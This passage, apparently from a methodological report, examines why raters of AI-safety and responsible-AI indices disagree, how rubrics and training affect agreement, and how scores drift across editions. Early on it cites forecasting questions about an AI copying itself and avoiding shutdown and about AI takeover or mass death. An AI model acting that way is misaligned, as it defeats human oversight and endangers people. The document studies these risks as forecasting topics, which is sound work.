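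The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explains little of this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI.

Adversarial collaborations sometimes change views. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

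The participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions that would be settled by 2030 and might explain the gap. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. Questions about economic growth and most advances in AI's abilities mattered less. For instance, if AI solved novel mathematical problems, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% and the median worried participant at 20%.

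Sceptics would raise their median estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR found those abilities. The expected effect is small because they thought there was only a 1% chance of that. There is also a mathematical limit on how much people can expect to change their minds. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone who now says 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1% or above.

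Disagreement about timing seems to explain more of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median worried participant). But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

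That last question also covered a wider range of outcomes, such as very low human well-being, which could explain some of the agreement but probably isn't the main reason for it. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, which is also broader than extinction or permanent collapse, the medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people worried about AI risk and sceptics could summarise each other's arguments well, and concluded that misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's argument that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics themselves argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Both groups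 were multiplying probabilities along a chain of events, but they disagreed about whether survival or extinction was the default outcome.

The researchers also describe a difference in worldview, with the worried participants putting more trust in theoretical arguments that have many steps. Another reader objected that this trust might just follow from the position those participants were defending. Sceptics can point to a long history without AI catastrophes, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen.

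### Error or information

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the two sides' disagreements by whether the premises in dispute are definitional, factual, causal or moral. Clearer wording or better evidence could in principle settle all but the moral disagreements. The Delphi study's question of who ought to be responsible for a risk resembles these moral disagreements.

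Much of the disagreement in these studies is plainly error. A security professional who rates the same flaw differently after nine months seems unlikely to be doing so on principle, and a committee that misses an incorrect proof has made a mistake. Organisers should reduce this sort of disagreement where they can, and publish its size so that readers know how far to trust a score.

Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers can't avoid errors, some inconsistency may be better than making the same error every time, because consistent errors would always exclude the same kind of paper. Among papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later.

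The psychiatrists' study is the best argument for publishing raters' disagreements instead of averaging their scores. The researchers doubt that more training would have helped, because it might only have made the psychiatrists conform to one another. As one of them said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers suggest that raters declare their approach in advance so that a publisher can report scores for each approach separately. They would also treat wide disagreement about a reply as a reason for closer human oversight.

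However, a lasting disagreement can come from a mistake rather than a difference of principle. In the CVSS survey, 57% of users counted the availability of data under a heading that the official guide reserves for the availability of the service, and many of them may have done so for years. Showing these raters the rule would help distinguish the two causes. Raters who then change their score had made a mistake, while those who say the rule is wrong disagree about what the score should measure.

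Forecasts of extinction are harder to handle. Raters disagree about what will happen, so at least one side is badly wrong, but nobody can show which side in time for the answer to be useful. The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration gave an average final forecast of about 12%, which represents neither the sceptics nor the worried group, so publishing each group's median is much more informative.

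Splitting the question can often separate facts from values in ratings of companies and AI systems. The psychiatrists could have recorded whether each reply said that it came from an AI and whether it suggested professional help. They would probably have agreed on almost all 360 replies. The publisher of the score could then decide separately and openly whether a good reply must include these statements, and readers could reject that decision.

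## Training raters and testing the rubric before scoring

Organisers can remove some disagreement before anyone scores a company or a country. A careful team writes criteria that raters can check, tries them on a few people, supplies scored examples and trains the raters. Everyone then scores the same few items independently. The team computes agreement, revises the weak criteria and only then divides the work. Each step acts on different causes of disagreement:

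| Step | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Observable criteria | Raters look for different things, or weigh them differently |
| Pilot with raters thinking aloud | Raters understand a question differently from its author |
| Scored examples and training | Raters use the same scale more strictly or leniently |
| Common set, agreement check and revision | Ambiguities that nobody noticed in the rubric |
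| Double-scoring of a sample | Slips and missed documents once raters work alone |
| Adjudication and a record of precedents | Different answers to the same unclear case |

Most of the evidence that these steps work comes from medicine, where researchers have run controlled studies of rater training.

### Making a vague criterion checkable

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is a rubric for companies' policies on catastrophic risk. It has seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. Graders grade each one from A to F, guided by 21 narrower questions.

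Each grade depends on how fully a policy satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A small company might put great effort into a policy that still needs work throughout, and each grader would have to decide whether the effort or the room for improvement matters more. The paper acknowledges that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart. It also includes no sample commitments, so graders have no example of an A.

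The compliance criterion asks how likely a company is to keep its commitments. Three narrower questions could replace it:

1. Does the policy name an executive whose main job is managing risk?
2. Does it require an internal audit, at least once a year, of whether staff follow the policy?
3. Does it let staff report breaches to someone outside their line of management?

Two raters reading the same policy should nearly always give the same answers to the rubric's questions. Stelling and colleagues already score 12 companies on criteria similar to two of those questions. Seven of the companies got 0% for internal audit, and only Anthropic got more than 25% for having an executive risk officer.

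However, the new questions leave out much of what the old one covered. GovAI wants graders to consider whether staff would follow the policy even when they found it a chore. Under the new questions, a company could appoint a risk officer whom everybody ignores and still get full marks. Another company's staff might refuse to release a dangerous model, but the company would score nothing if it had published none of the three commitments.

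Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on the number of raters. If $R$ is the reliability of a score, and $q$ is the correlation between what the criteria measure and the quality that readers care about, then the correlation between the score and that quality is

$$q\sqrt{R}$$

Suppose a broad grade measures the right thing ($q = 1$) but has a single-rater reliability of only 0.4, while checkable questions have a reliability of 0.9:

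| | One rater | Average of seven raters |
|---|---|---|
| Broad grade | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Checkable questions, $q = 0.8$ | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Checkable questions, $q = 0.6$ | 0.57 | 0.60 |

With one rater, the checkable questions do better than the broad grade if documents reflect quality well. With seven, the broad grade does better whether or not they do, because averaging removes much of the broad grade's error but can't restore what the narrow questions leave out. Checkable questions therefore suit a country index with one researcher per country better than a panel that grades companies. However, the example overstates how well the broad grade does, because it ignores errors that reviewers share.

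Stelling and colleagues expect policies that do well on their 65 specific criteria to do well on broader rubrics too. Experts could test this by grading the same 12 policies from A to F. An index could also publish both kinds of score so that readers can see where they differ.

A written rubric can raise agreement between raters a lot. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI models graded the seriousness of omissions from clinical notes. Two models grading without a rubric had a kappa of 0.18, and two grading with one had 0.66. The two pairs were not the same models, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. The rubric also changed the grades themselves. One family of models rated 51% of a set of omissions critical without the rubric and 64% with it.

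A bad rubric can make ratings worse. People also struggled to compare AI answers when they used rubrics written by an AI model, and *RubricBench* (2026) concludes that the main problem was the quality of the rubrics, not the evaluators' reasoning.

### Rules for missing evidence

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers seem to have differed over how to treat missing evidence. An index's designers can settle this before scoring begins. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* sets out the rules for the AI Pluralism Index, which rates how far the people affected by AI can influence the organisations that build it. Companies earn credit only for practices backed by public evidence, such as a dated policy or an audit report. Private assurances and documents behind a login don't count. A company counts as supporting a language only if it has translated at least three of four things: the interface,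 the help pages, the policies and the complaints process.

When raters can't find out whether a company does something, they record "unknown". The index then calculates one score that treats unknowns as 0, one that leaves them out and one that treats them as 1. It also reports *coverage*, the share of indicators for which raters had evidence.

In the pilot results, with unknowns left out, OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 and Anthropic 0.20. But coverage was only about 40% for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. If coverage was similar across the index's four areas, the lowest possible scores, with every unknown counted as 0, are $0.32 \times 0.40 = 0.13$ for OpenAI and 0.06 for Anthropic. The highest, with every unknown counted as 1, are $0.13 + 0.60 = 0.73$ for OpenAI and 0.78 for Anthropic, which would put Anthropic ahead.

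Even these rules leave it unclear when raters should record a 0 and when they should record an unknown. In the longer version of the paper, *Measuring What Matters* (2025), the general scoring table assigns a 0 when there is no verifiable document, while the formulas treat unknowns separately. Suppose a company gets full marks on three of ten indicators and raters find nothing on the other seven. If unknowns are left out of the calculation, the company scores 0.3 when raters record seven zeros and 1.0 when they record seven unknowns. Raters would need a clear instruction on when to use each.

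### Piloting the rubric

Saeri and colleagues tested their severity scale on six experts, who explained their thinking aloud as they used it. This can expose misunderstandings that agreement statistics miss, because two people may choose the same score for different reasons.

The draft scale defined a financial loss as "catastrophic" from $10 billion. The pilot showed that this was too low, because some AI risks were already estimated to cause more damage than that each year, and experts would have had to rate existing losses as catastrophic. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, in line with other work on global catastrophes, but did not raise the upper limit of "severe", so a $50 billion loss fitted neither level.

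Fixing one fault in the rubric created another, so organisers need to test the revised version as well. They could have found this gap without experts by checking that losses of $5 billion, $50 billion and $500 billion each matched exactly one level.

The final survey also had no suitable way to rate harm to AI systems themselves. Experts were instructed to adapt the descriptions for human and civil rights. They found this hard, and the researchers left that risk out of their charts.

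A small pilot is good at finding common problems but can easily miss rarer ones. If a share $p$ of experts would stumble over a question, the chance that at least one of $n$ pilot experts does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Six experts have an 88% chance of exposing a problem that affects 30% of raters, but only a 47% chance if it affects 10%.

### Does training work?

In *frame-of-reference training*, raters score examples of good, middling and poor work, then compare their scores with a benchmark and discuss the differences. For an AI index, the examples could be files on fictional companies, one for each grade. Anchoring vignettes are similar examples that statisticians use to correct scores afterwards.

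In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 75 professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about a nine-point scale for grant proposals. Those who watched it chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others, and their ICC was 0.89, compared with 0.61. Experienced reviewers, who had served on an average of 19 panels, needed the training as much as novices did.

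However, participants in the experiment only matched four short descriptions, taken word for word from the scale's definitions, to the right numbers. They did not read any proposals. The video taught them what the numbers meant, which is useful, but judging a real proposal is much harder. The researchers call their result a probable best case.

Training has done less for people who judge real performances. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reviewed 14 studies with comparison groups and found no effect in ten. Many were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The one high-quality study gave doctors a four-day workshop, and their agreement was still better eight months later.

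*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results in 20 studies. In the largest randomised trial, with 171 examiners from 12 medical schools, the trained group spent 35 minutes on two scored videos and a discussion. Their overall accuracy was no better than the control group's, but they scored borderline performances more accurately, and the most extreme examiners moved closer to the rest. If that also holds for rating AI companies, the best examples to give raters would be near an important boundary, such as between passing and failing.

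Several studies in the review found that training made examiners stricter. An index that introduces training could therefore report lower grades even if the companies haven't changed. Examiners also paid less attention to an example when they already knew its benchmark score, and some rejected the benchmark if they found the reasons for it unconvincing. It seems better to have raters score each example first and then show them the benchmark with a full explanation.

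Training raters and testing the rubric don't help much when raters disagree about what deserves a good score. The psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* still applied different principles after practising together.

### Scoring a common set

Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of the whole procedure, in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*. Reviewers of medical research often judge whether a study's design could have biased its results. Like raters of AI companies, they read documents, answer a list of questions and choose a level for each of several areas.

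Six raters first scored 20 studies using only the published instructions. They then went through every question together, spent two four-hour meetings settling their disagreements, and wrote a manual of decision rules. When they scored 22 new studies, their agreement on the overall rating, measured by Gwet's AC1, rose from 0.07 to 0.48. Agreement improved clearly in two of the four areas but hardly changed in the other two.

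There was no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain. About 81% of the studies also received an overall rating of "high risk", so the higher AC1 may not mean that raters got better at spotting exceptions.

In an experiment by da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training*, four inexperienced students rated 56 clinical trials. Two had only a lecture and optional reading, while the other two had about eight hours of training with detailed decision rules. The weighted kappas were:

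| | Minimal training | Intensive training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the pair | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Agreement with two experienced raters | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The ranges cover different questions in the rubric. After intensive training, the pair agreed almost perfectly with each other but much less well with the experienced raters. Even the comparison with the experienced raters favours the trained pair, because those raters used the same instructions and one of them had done the training. Each group had only two students, so the result could also partly reflect who was in each pair.

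Training can lead a team to agree on a standard that other teams don't share. Kaiser and colleagues warn that another group might be "calibrated" differently, and *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* found limited agreement between the consensus ratings that separate teams gave the same studies. For a published index, outsiders should score part of the common set using only the written rubric.

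Some organisers require raters to reach a set level of agreement before rating alone. In *Are We on Course Yet?*, raters of school behaviour plans had to match the lead researcher on 80% of scores for two practice plans. In *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, raters of a parenting programme needed an average ICC above 0.70 with a lead rater. One trainee never reached that threshold and contributed no ratings.

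Such tests can screen out careless raters, but weak raters may pass by luck if they can retake them. Someone with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A test that scores raters by their agreement with one lead rater excludes anyone who has good reasons to disagree, which would be a serious loss on a panel chosen for its range of views.

Agreement on each criterion is the most useful result of a common set, because it shows which criteria to rewrite. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, one criterion that needed rewriting was vulnerability scanning, because documents could describe a scan that nobody enforced. The paper suggests naming more specific evidence. For instance, the rubric could require a file showing that the project automatically blocks code that fails the scan. Raters should then try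 the new wording on new items, since they have already discussed the old ones.

Training raters and testing the rubric takes time, but may save some later. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials*, spent about 40 hours practising and writing instructions for one review. Agreement was 0.11 on the first five trials they scored with the instructions and 0.42 on the next 11. The average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. At that rate, the time saved would make up for the preparation after about 19 trials, though raters probably got faster with practice too.

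### Checks once the work is divided

Raters who did well on a common set can still make mistakes later. In *Are We on Course Yet?*, a second rater independently scored 20% of each person's plans, and agreement ranged from 75% to 97%. A random sample works best if raters don't know which items it includes. In an index of 135 countries, 20% would be 27 countries. That is enough to reveal a serious problem but too few for a precise kappa on any one indicator.

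GovAI's rubric paper suggests three ways of applying its grades, which handle disagreement between graders differently. In a survey, graders work alone, so organisers can measure how far they agree. A Delphi study adds a workshop, which can clear up misreadings, but graders may follow prominent colleagues instead of the best arguments. In an audit, graders see confidential documents and can interview staff, which helps fill in missing information but depends on the company's cooperation.

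For the AI Pluralism Index, a panel settles disputed scores and records its reasons as precedents for similar cases. Such precedents can greatly affect scores. In *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026) reviewed trials of remote therapy for alcohol and drug use, in which some participants had dropped out. The team decided that people with missing results had probably relapsed, so a trial that counted them as relapsed could get the best rating for missing data, while one that estimated their results with a more elaborate statistical method could get only the worst.

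One decision of this kind can move many items from one end of the scale to the other. D'Souza and colleagues kept a record of their decisions and sometimes had to change earlier ratings. If the raters for an AI index settle a new question halfway through, they should also record the decision and change earlier scores where needed. Otherwise, companies scored early will face a different standard from those scored late.

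### Letting companies reply

Companies know things that raters have missed, so asking them to check a draft can correct mistakes. But they have little reason to report mistakes in their favour.

Suppose two companies each deserve 50 points out of 100. Raters wrongly deny each company five points and wrongly award it five others, so both still score 50. The first company contests the five points it lost and provides proof, which raises its score to 55. The second doesn't reply and stays at 50. The corrections were all right and halved the number of errors in the first company's ratings, but its total is now less accurate and the two companies no longer tie.

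This may partly explain why companies that engaged more with the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored higher, although some of them also disclosed new information. To limit the bias, raters could recheck a random sample of the points each company won whenever they reconsider the points it lost. They could also invite challenges from people with no reason to favour the company. Mushkani lets anyone challenge a score in the AI Pluralism Index, and plans a short period before each release when outsiders can dispute the evidence or supply missing documents.

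## How the meaning of a score drifts

Even if a team has trained its raters and tested its rubric, a C in the second edition may not mean what it meant in the first. This change is *rubric drift*. It can happen because the organisers rewrite the rubric, because raters become stricter or more lenient while the text stays the same, or because groups of raters come to interpret the same text differently.

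The same score can mean different things even if the rubric's wording never changes. Suppose a rubric awards a point for "regular" external testing. If the organisers replace "regular" with "quarterly", anyone who compares the two versions can see the change. But even if the wording stays the same, raters who once accepted one test a year may come to expect one for every new model, or a team in Nairobi may accept one test a year while a team in Seoul expects four.

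### Harsher verdicts on unchanged AI models

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models, provides good evidence that standards shift. A visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie, or votes that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models with fixed versions, so the models could not have got worse.

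For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, so voters didn't change their minds about which model was better.

In the researchers' model, a voter rejects both answers when

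$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and $r$ is the lowest quality the voter will accept. If $r$ rises, more pairs fail, but the better answer is still the better answer.

New voters explain only part of the rise. Among visitors whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, though they tracked visitors by network address, which several people can use. Later arrivals were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Voters may also have asked harder questions over time. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the questions, but they had only labels for these, not the questions themselves.

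Grades for AI companies are more like Arena's "both are bad" vote than its choice of a winner, because the Future of Life Institute has its reviewers apply absolute standards. A reviewer who has got used to better safety policies could therefore lower the grade of a company that has changed nothing. The ranking of companies would probably drift less than their grades. The reviewers' written grading scales, which Arena's voters lack, may also slow the drift.

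### Criteria that change during grading

People can also revise their criteria within a single session. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners develop automatic checks for an AI model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Participants graded the model's outputs as good or bad while a tool wrote checks to match. As they graded more outputs, they redefined some criteria and added others, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Several realised they needed to change earlier grades.

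A follow-up, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), raises the question of how much of this drift is a real change in standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. If raters' criteria depend on the files they have just read, two careful raters who read the same files in a different order could end up with different standards.

Raters can interpret the same written criteria differently. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers confused correctness with depth or with being up to date, and seemed to use different methods on similar cases. Over the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

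In a country index, the meaning of a score could come to differ between whole regions, just as it can between separately trained teams. The difference would be visible only in countries that several teams score.

### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute changed the indicators, companies and reviewers in each of its last two editions:

| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Reviewers | Average score of the seven companies in all three |
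|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 7 | 6 | 1.40 |
| Winter 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 | 1.64 |
| Summer 2026 | 37 | 9 | 7 | 1.47 |

For Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attacks, because nobody could repeat them on newly released models. It replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments, including whether a company had endorsed the institute's own statement on superintelligence. For Summer 2026, it added military use and companies' responses to serious incidents, to cover more of the harm that AI does in the real world. (Even the count is uncertain. The Winter 2025 report refers to 34 earlier indicators, but the Summer 2025 report lists 33.)

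Adding companies to the index can change the industry's average even if no existing company changes. Alibaba Cloud joined in Winter 2025 because its model ranked in the top ten, and Mistral joined in Summer 2026, when the institute wanted at least one company from Europe. Between those two editions, the average fell from 1.56 to 1.27. For the eight companies in both editions, it fell only to 1.39. The rest of the drop came from adding Mistral, which scored 0.33.

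The institute also moved its indicator on lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing. If reviewers weight indicators equally, this halves the indicator's effect on the overall score, because it went from one of five indicators in its domain to one of ten. Google DeepMind, which the institute urged to lobby less against state regulation, rose from a D to a C− in governance and fell from a B to a C in information sharing. Anthropic, which the institute considered relatively supportive of regulation, fell from an A− to a B− in governance and kept its A− in information sharing. The move could explain part of these changes even if neither company changed its behavior.

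Trends are easiest to read in the three domains whose indicators stayed the same: risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. But even there, the panel may have shifted. In risk assessment, six of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in Summer 2025 got a better grade in Winter 2025, and Meta's stayed the same. By Summer 2026, the grades of five of the seven had fallen again. The companies may really have improved and then got worse. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave reviewers more information in Winter 2025 by answering the institute's survey. But a lenient panel between two stricter ones would produce the same pattern.

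DeepSeek's overall score rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47. In Winter 2025 the institute began giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, so they would not judge Chinese companies by Western disclosure habits. That might account for some of the rise, but not the fall, since reviewers were still given the explanation in Summer 2026. By then, two reviewers had left and one had joined.

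Despite all these changes, no company got more than a D+ for existential safety in any of the three editions, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in the same order each time. Drift would have to be large to produce either result. But a letter grade can change when the underlying score barely does. In the Future of Life Institute's table of results, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in Summer 2026, though its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28.

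### New indicators and narrower evidence

Wan and colleagues changed the Foundation Model Transparency Index more thoroughly. For the 2025 edition, they kept nine indicators, added 55 new ones, and made another 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Some changes made points harder to earn. For example, companies must now publish code and prompts for an evaluation to count as reproducible. Other changes made points easier to earn. A company need only disclose its five largest data sources, and it can earn a point for a figure it doesn't have by naming the supplier that does. The team also added subjects that have become more important since 2023, such as synthetic data.

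New indicators, new companies or a drop in company-written reports from 14 to seven could have lowered the average score, though Wan and colleagues conclude from the fall that transparency has declined. Comparing the same companies over time removes only the effect of the new companies. Mistral, for example, lost 37 points, more than any other company, but it had also stopped submitting a report.

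Specific disclosures are more reliable evidence. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a step back under any rubric. Rankings also help. Among the six companies that the team scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. A rubric that became equally harder for every company wouldn't change their order, but new indicators on which those two were weak could.

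The earlier rise in the average, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, is easier to interpret because the indicators stayed the same. But in 2024 the team had companies submit reports for the first time, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise therefore came from disclosures that companies made for the index.

SaferAI kept scoring companies' management of catastrophic risk but narrowed the evidence it used. In its first round in 2024, it used all of a company's public documents, including research papers. Later, Stelling and colleagues used only published safety frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a continuing commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once. Using all public documents could also favour companies that publish a lot, and the documents that accompany individual models vary too much in detail to compare.

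These are good reasons, but a company may have scored lower than in 2024 only because its research no longer counted. The choice of evidence can even change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, which also considers other safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed, which should make later rounds comparable with this one. Readers can also compare the frameworks themselves. For example, xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out, and a change in scoring could not explain that difference.

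### Re-scoring the old evidence

Suppose a company scores 2.1 one year and 1.7 the next, after the organisers have revised the rubric and replaced some reviewers. They then give the new panel last year's file on the company. Under the new rubric, the panel scores it at 1.8. The fall of 0.4 splits into two parts:

$$1.7 - 2.1 = \underbrace{(1.8 - 2.1)}_{\text{rubric and panel: } -0.3} + \underbrace{(1.7 - 1.8)}_{\text{company: } -0.1}$$

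The scores of 2.1 and 1.8 are for the same evidence, so the company can't have caused the 0.3 difference between them. The scores of 1.8 and 1.7 come from the same panel and rubric, so the 0.1 difference reflects what changed at the company. A newspaper that reported a fall of 0.4 in the company's safety would make the decline look four times as large as it was.

To separate the effect of the new rubric from that of the new panel, the new reviewers would also have to grade the old file under the old rubric. If they gave it 2.0, the change of panel would account for 0.1 of the fall and the new rubric for 0.2.

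Large school-testing programmes do something similar when they have this year's markers re-mark some of last year's scripts. Re-scoring is harder with companies because reviewers know what happened next. They may give a company less credit for making a pledge if it has since abandoned that pledge.

The remaining 0.1 may also be noise. If each of the new panel's two scores has an independent standard error of 0.15, the difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4. The split can also depend on the rubric. If the company dropped a practice that only the new rubric rewards, its score under the old rubric would not fall.

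### Catching drift early

Organisers can also hide an item that raters have already scored among new ones. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) used this method with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea. About three weeks later, they rated another set without knowing that it would include the same human-written idea.

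The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Because that interval includes zero, it is unclear whether the group's standards drifted at all, despite the paper's title. The study shows more clearly that individuals were inconsistent. One researcher's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed.

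The repeated idea still helped Zhang and colleagues check whether their AI system had improved. They tuned the system to the first set of ratings between the two rounds, and the ideas it then selected seemed better. The improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's score.

A small panel would need many hidden repeats. If $s$ is the typical error in one score and raters produce $N$ independent pairs of repeated scores, the 95% margin on the estimated drift is

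$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{2}\, s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In the Duke study, $s$ was 1.585. If seven reviewers each re-graded nine files, they would produce 63 pairs, as many as in that study, and the margin would be about 0.55 points out of 10. That is equivalent to about 0.24 points on the Future of Life Institute's 4.3-point scale, which is as large as the seven companies' average rise between Summer and Winter 2025.

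Raters would also recognise a real company's file, so organisers could instead use files on fictional companies that they haven't discussed with raters in training. These files can serve as fixed references even if raters remember them. If a panel marks every unchanged file 0.3 lower than last year, its standards have probably risen by about 0.3, and the organisers can adjust the other scores. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment on Arena. They estimated each month's drift from votes on other models and subtracted it from the votes on the model being measured, which cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

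Keeping some of the same raters helps too. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell served on all three of the Future of Life Institute's panels, so the institute could publish the trend in their combined grades, at least for domains that all four graded. This would remove the effect of new reviewers, but not the effect of any change in the four reviewers' standards.

At a minimum, organisers should number each version of a rubric, list what changed and why, and publish scores under both versions in the year they switch. They should also record the version of any AI rater, since an update can suddenly change how it scores.

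### When standards should rise

Preventing all drift would be a mistake. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Safety tests that were adequate for a chatbot in 2023 would be far too weak for such a model. A company graded on a rubric frozen in 2023 could keep full marks while its precautions fell further behind its technology.

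An index could publish one score on a fixed standard and another on a current one, since a single score can't show both whether a company has improved and whether it is doing enough. Suppose a company's score rises from 2.0 to 2.3 on the fixed standard, but it gets only 1.7 on the current one. The company is doing more than it used to, but less than its models now require.

The reason for a higher standard also matters. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters chose "both are bad" about a fifth of the time in both months. Voters apparently got used to better answers. If safety reviewers become stricter only because they are used to better paperwork, a company's grade can fall even though its models are no more dangerous.

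## Correcting for strict and lenient raters across countries

In a country index, each researcher usually rates a different country, so a strict researcher lowers that country's score and can change the ranking. Statisticians can correct for this, but only if the researchers have also scored something in common.

### How the Global Index on Responsible AI checks its scores

The second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, scores 135 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they govern AI and protect human rights. It relied on 135 local researchers. A few may have covered more than one country, since the organisers asked research organisations in Europe and North America, in the index's *Invitation to Collaborate*, to collect data for one or more countries each.

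More than 1,000 people applied to work on the Global Index on Responsible AI as researchers, coordinators or reviewers, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The call for country researchers offered $1,000 to $3,000 for 60 to 80 hours of work (reposted by Ogar, *Join the Global Index on Responsible AI as a Country Researcher*, 2025). Training was mandatory, and researchers received a handbook with definitions and examples.

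According to the methodology in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), three groups then check each questionnaire. A coordinator or regional supervisor looks for gaps. A global reviewer assesses the researcher's evidence and decisions, and can send the questionnaire back several times. Finally, a central team looks for inconsistencies between countries. Researchers and reviewers can also bring unclear cases to a central forum, so that similar cases get the same answer everywhere.

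These checks should catch many mistakes and some differences in strictness. But Adeleke and colleagues do not report having two people score any country independently, or give a rate of agreement. The global reviewers see the researcher's answers first, so, like SaferAI's reviewers, they may leave an answer unchanged if it seems defensible.

The index's design limits how much one strict researcher can lower a country's score. Existing international datasets supply 30% of the score, and many survey questions are factual, such as whether a law is binding. Nigeria scored 51 on AI policy and South Africa 11, and strictness is unlikely to explain much of a gap that large.

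Other questions leave more room for judgment. If a country has only one policy on a topic, and that policy covers only the state or only private organisations, the index halves its points. Suppose the policy is a guideline on AI in hiring, addressed to "organisations". A researcher who thinks "organisations" includes public bodies could give it 8 of the topic's 22 points, while one who doesn't could give it only 4.

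Scores also depend on how thoroughly a researcher searches. Each government initiative adds 2 of the 22 points, up to a limit of three initiatives. AI policy makes up 60% of the score, spread over five areas with three or four topics each. In an area with three topics, one more initiative therefore adds

$$\frac{2}{22} \times 100 \times \frac{0.6}{5 \times 3} \approx 0.36$$

points to the country's final score. In an area with four topics it adds 0.27. The researchers found about six initiatives per country on average. If Jordan's researcher had found six more, and all of them counted, Jordan would have gained about two points and risen from 49th place to 44th or 45th.

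### One score and two unknowns

Suppose a country scores 60. It may deserve 70 and have a researcher who is 10 points too strict, or it may deserve 55 and have one who is 5 points too lenient:

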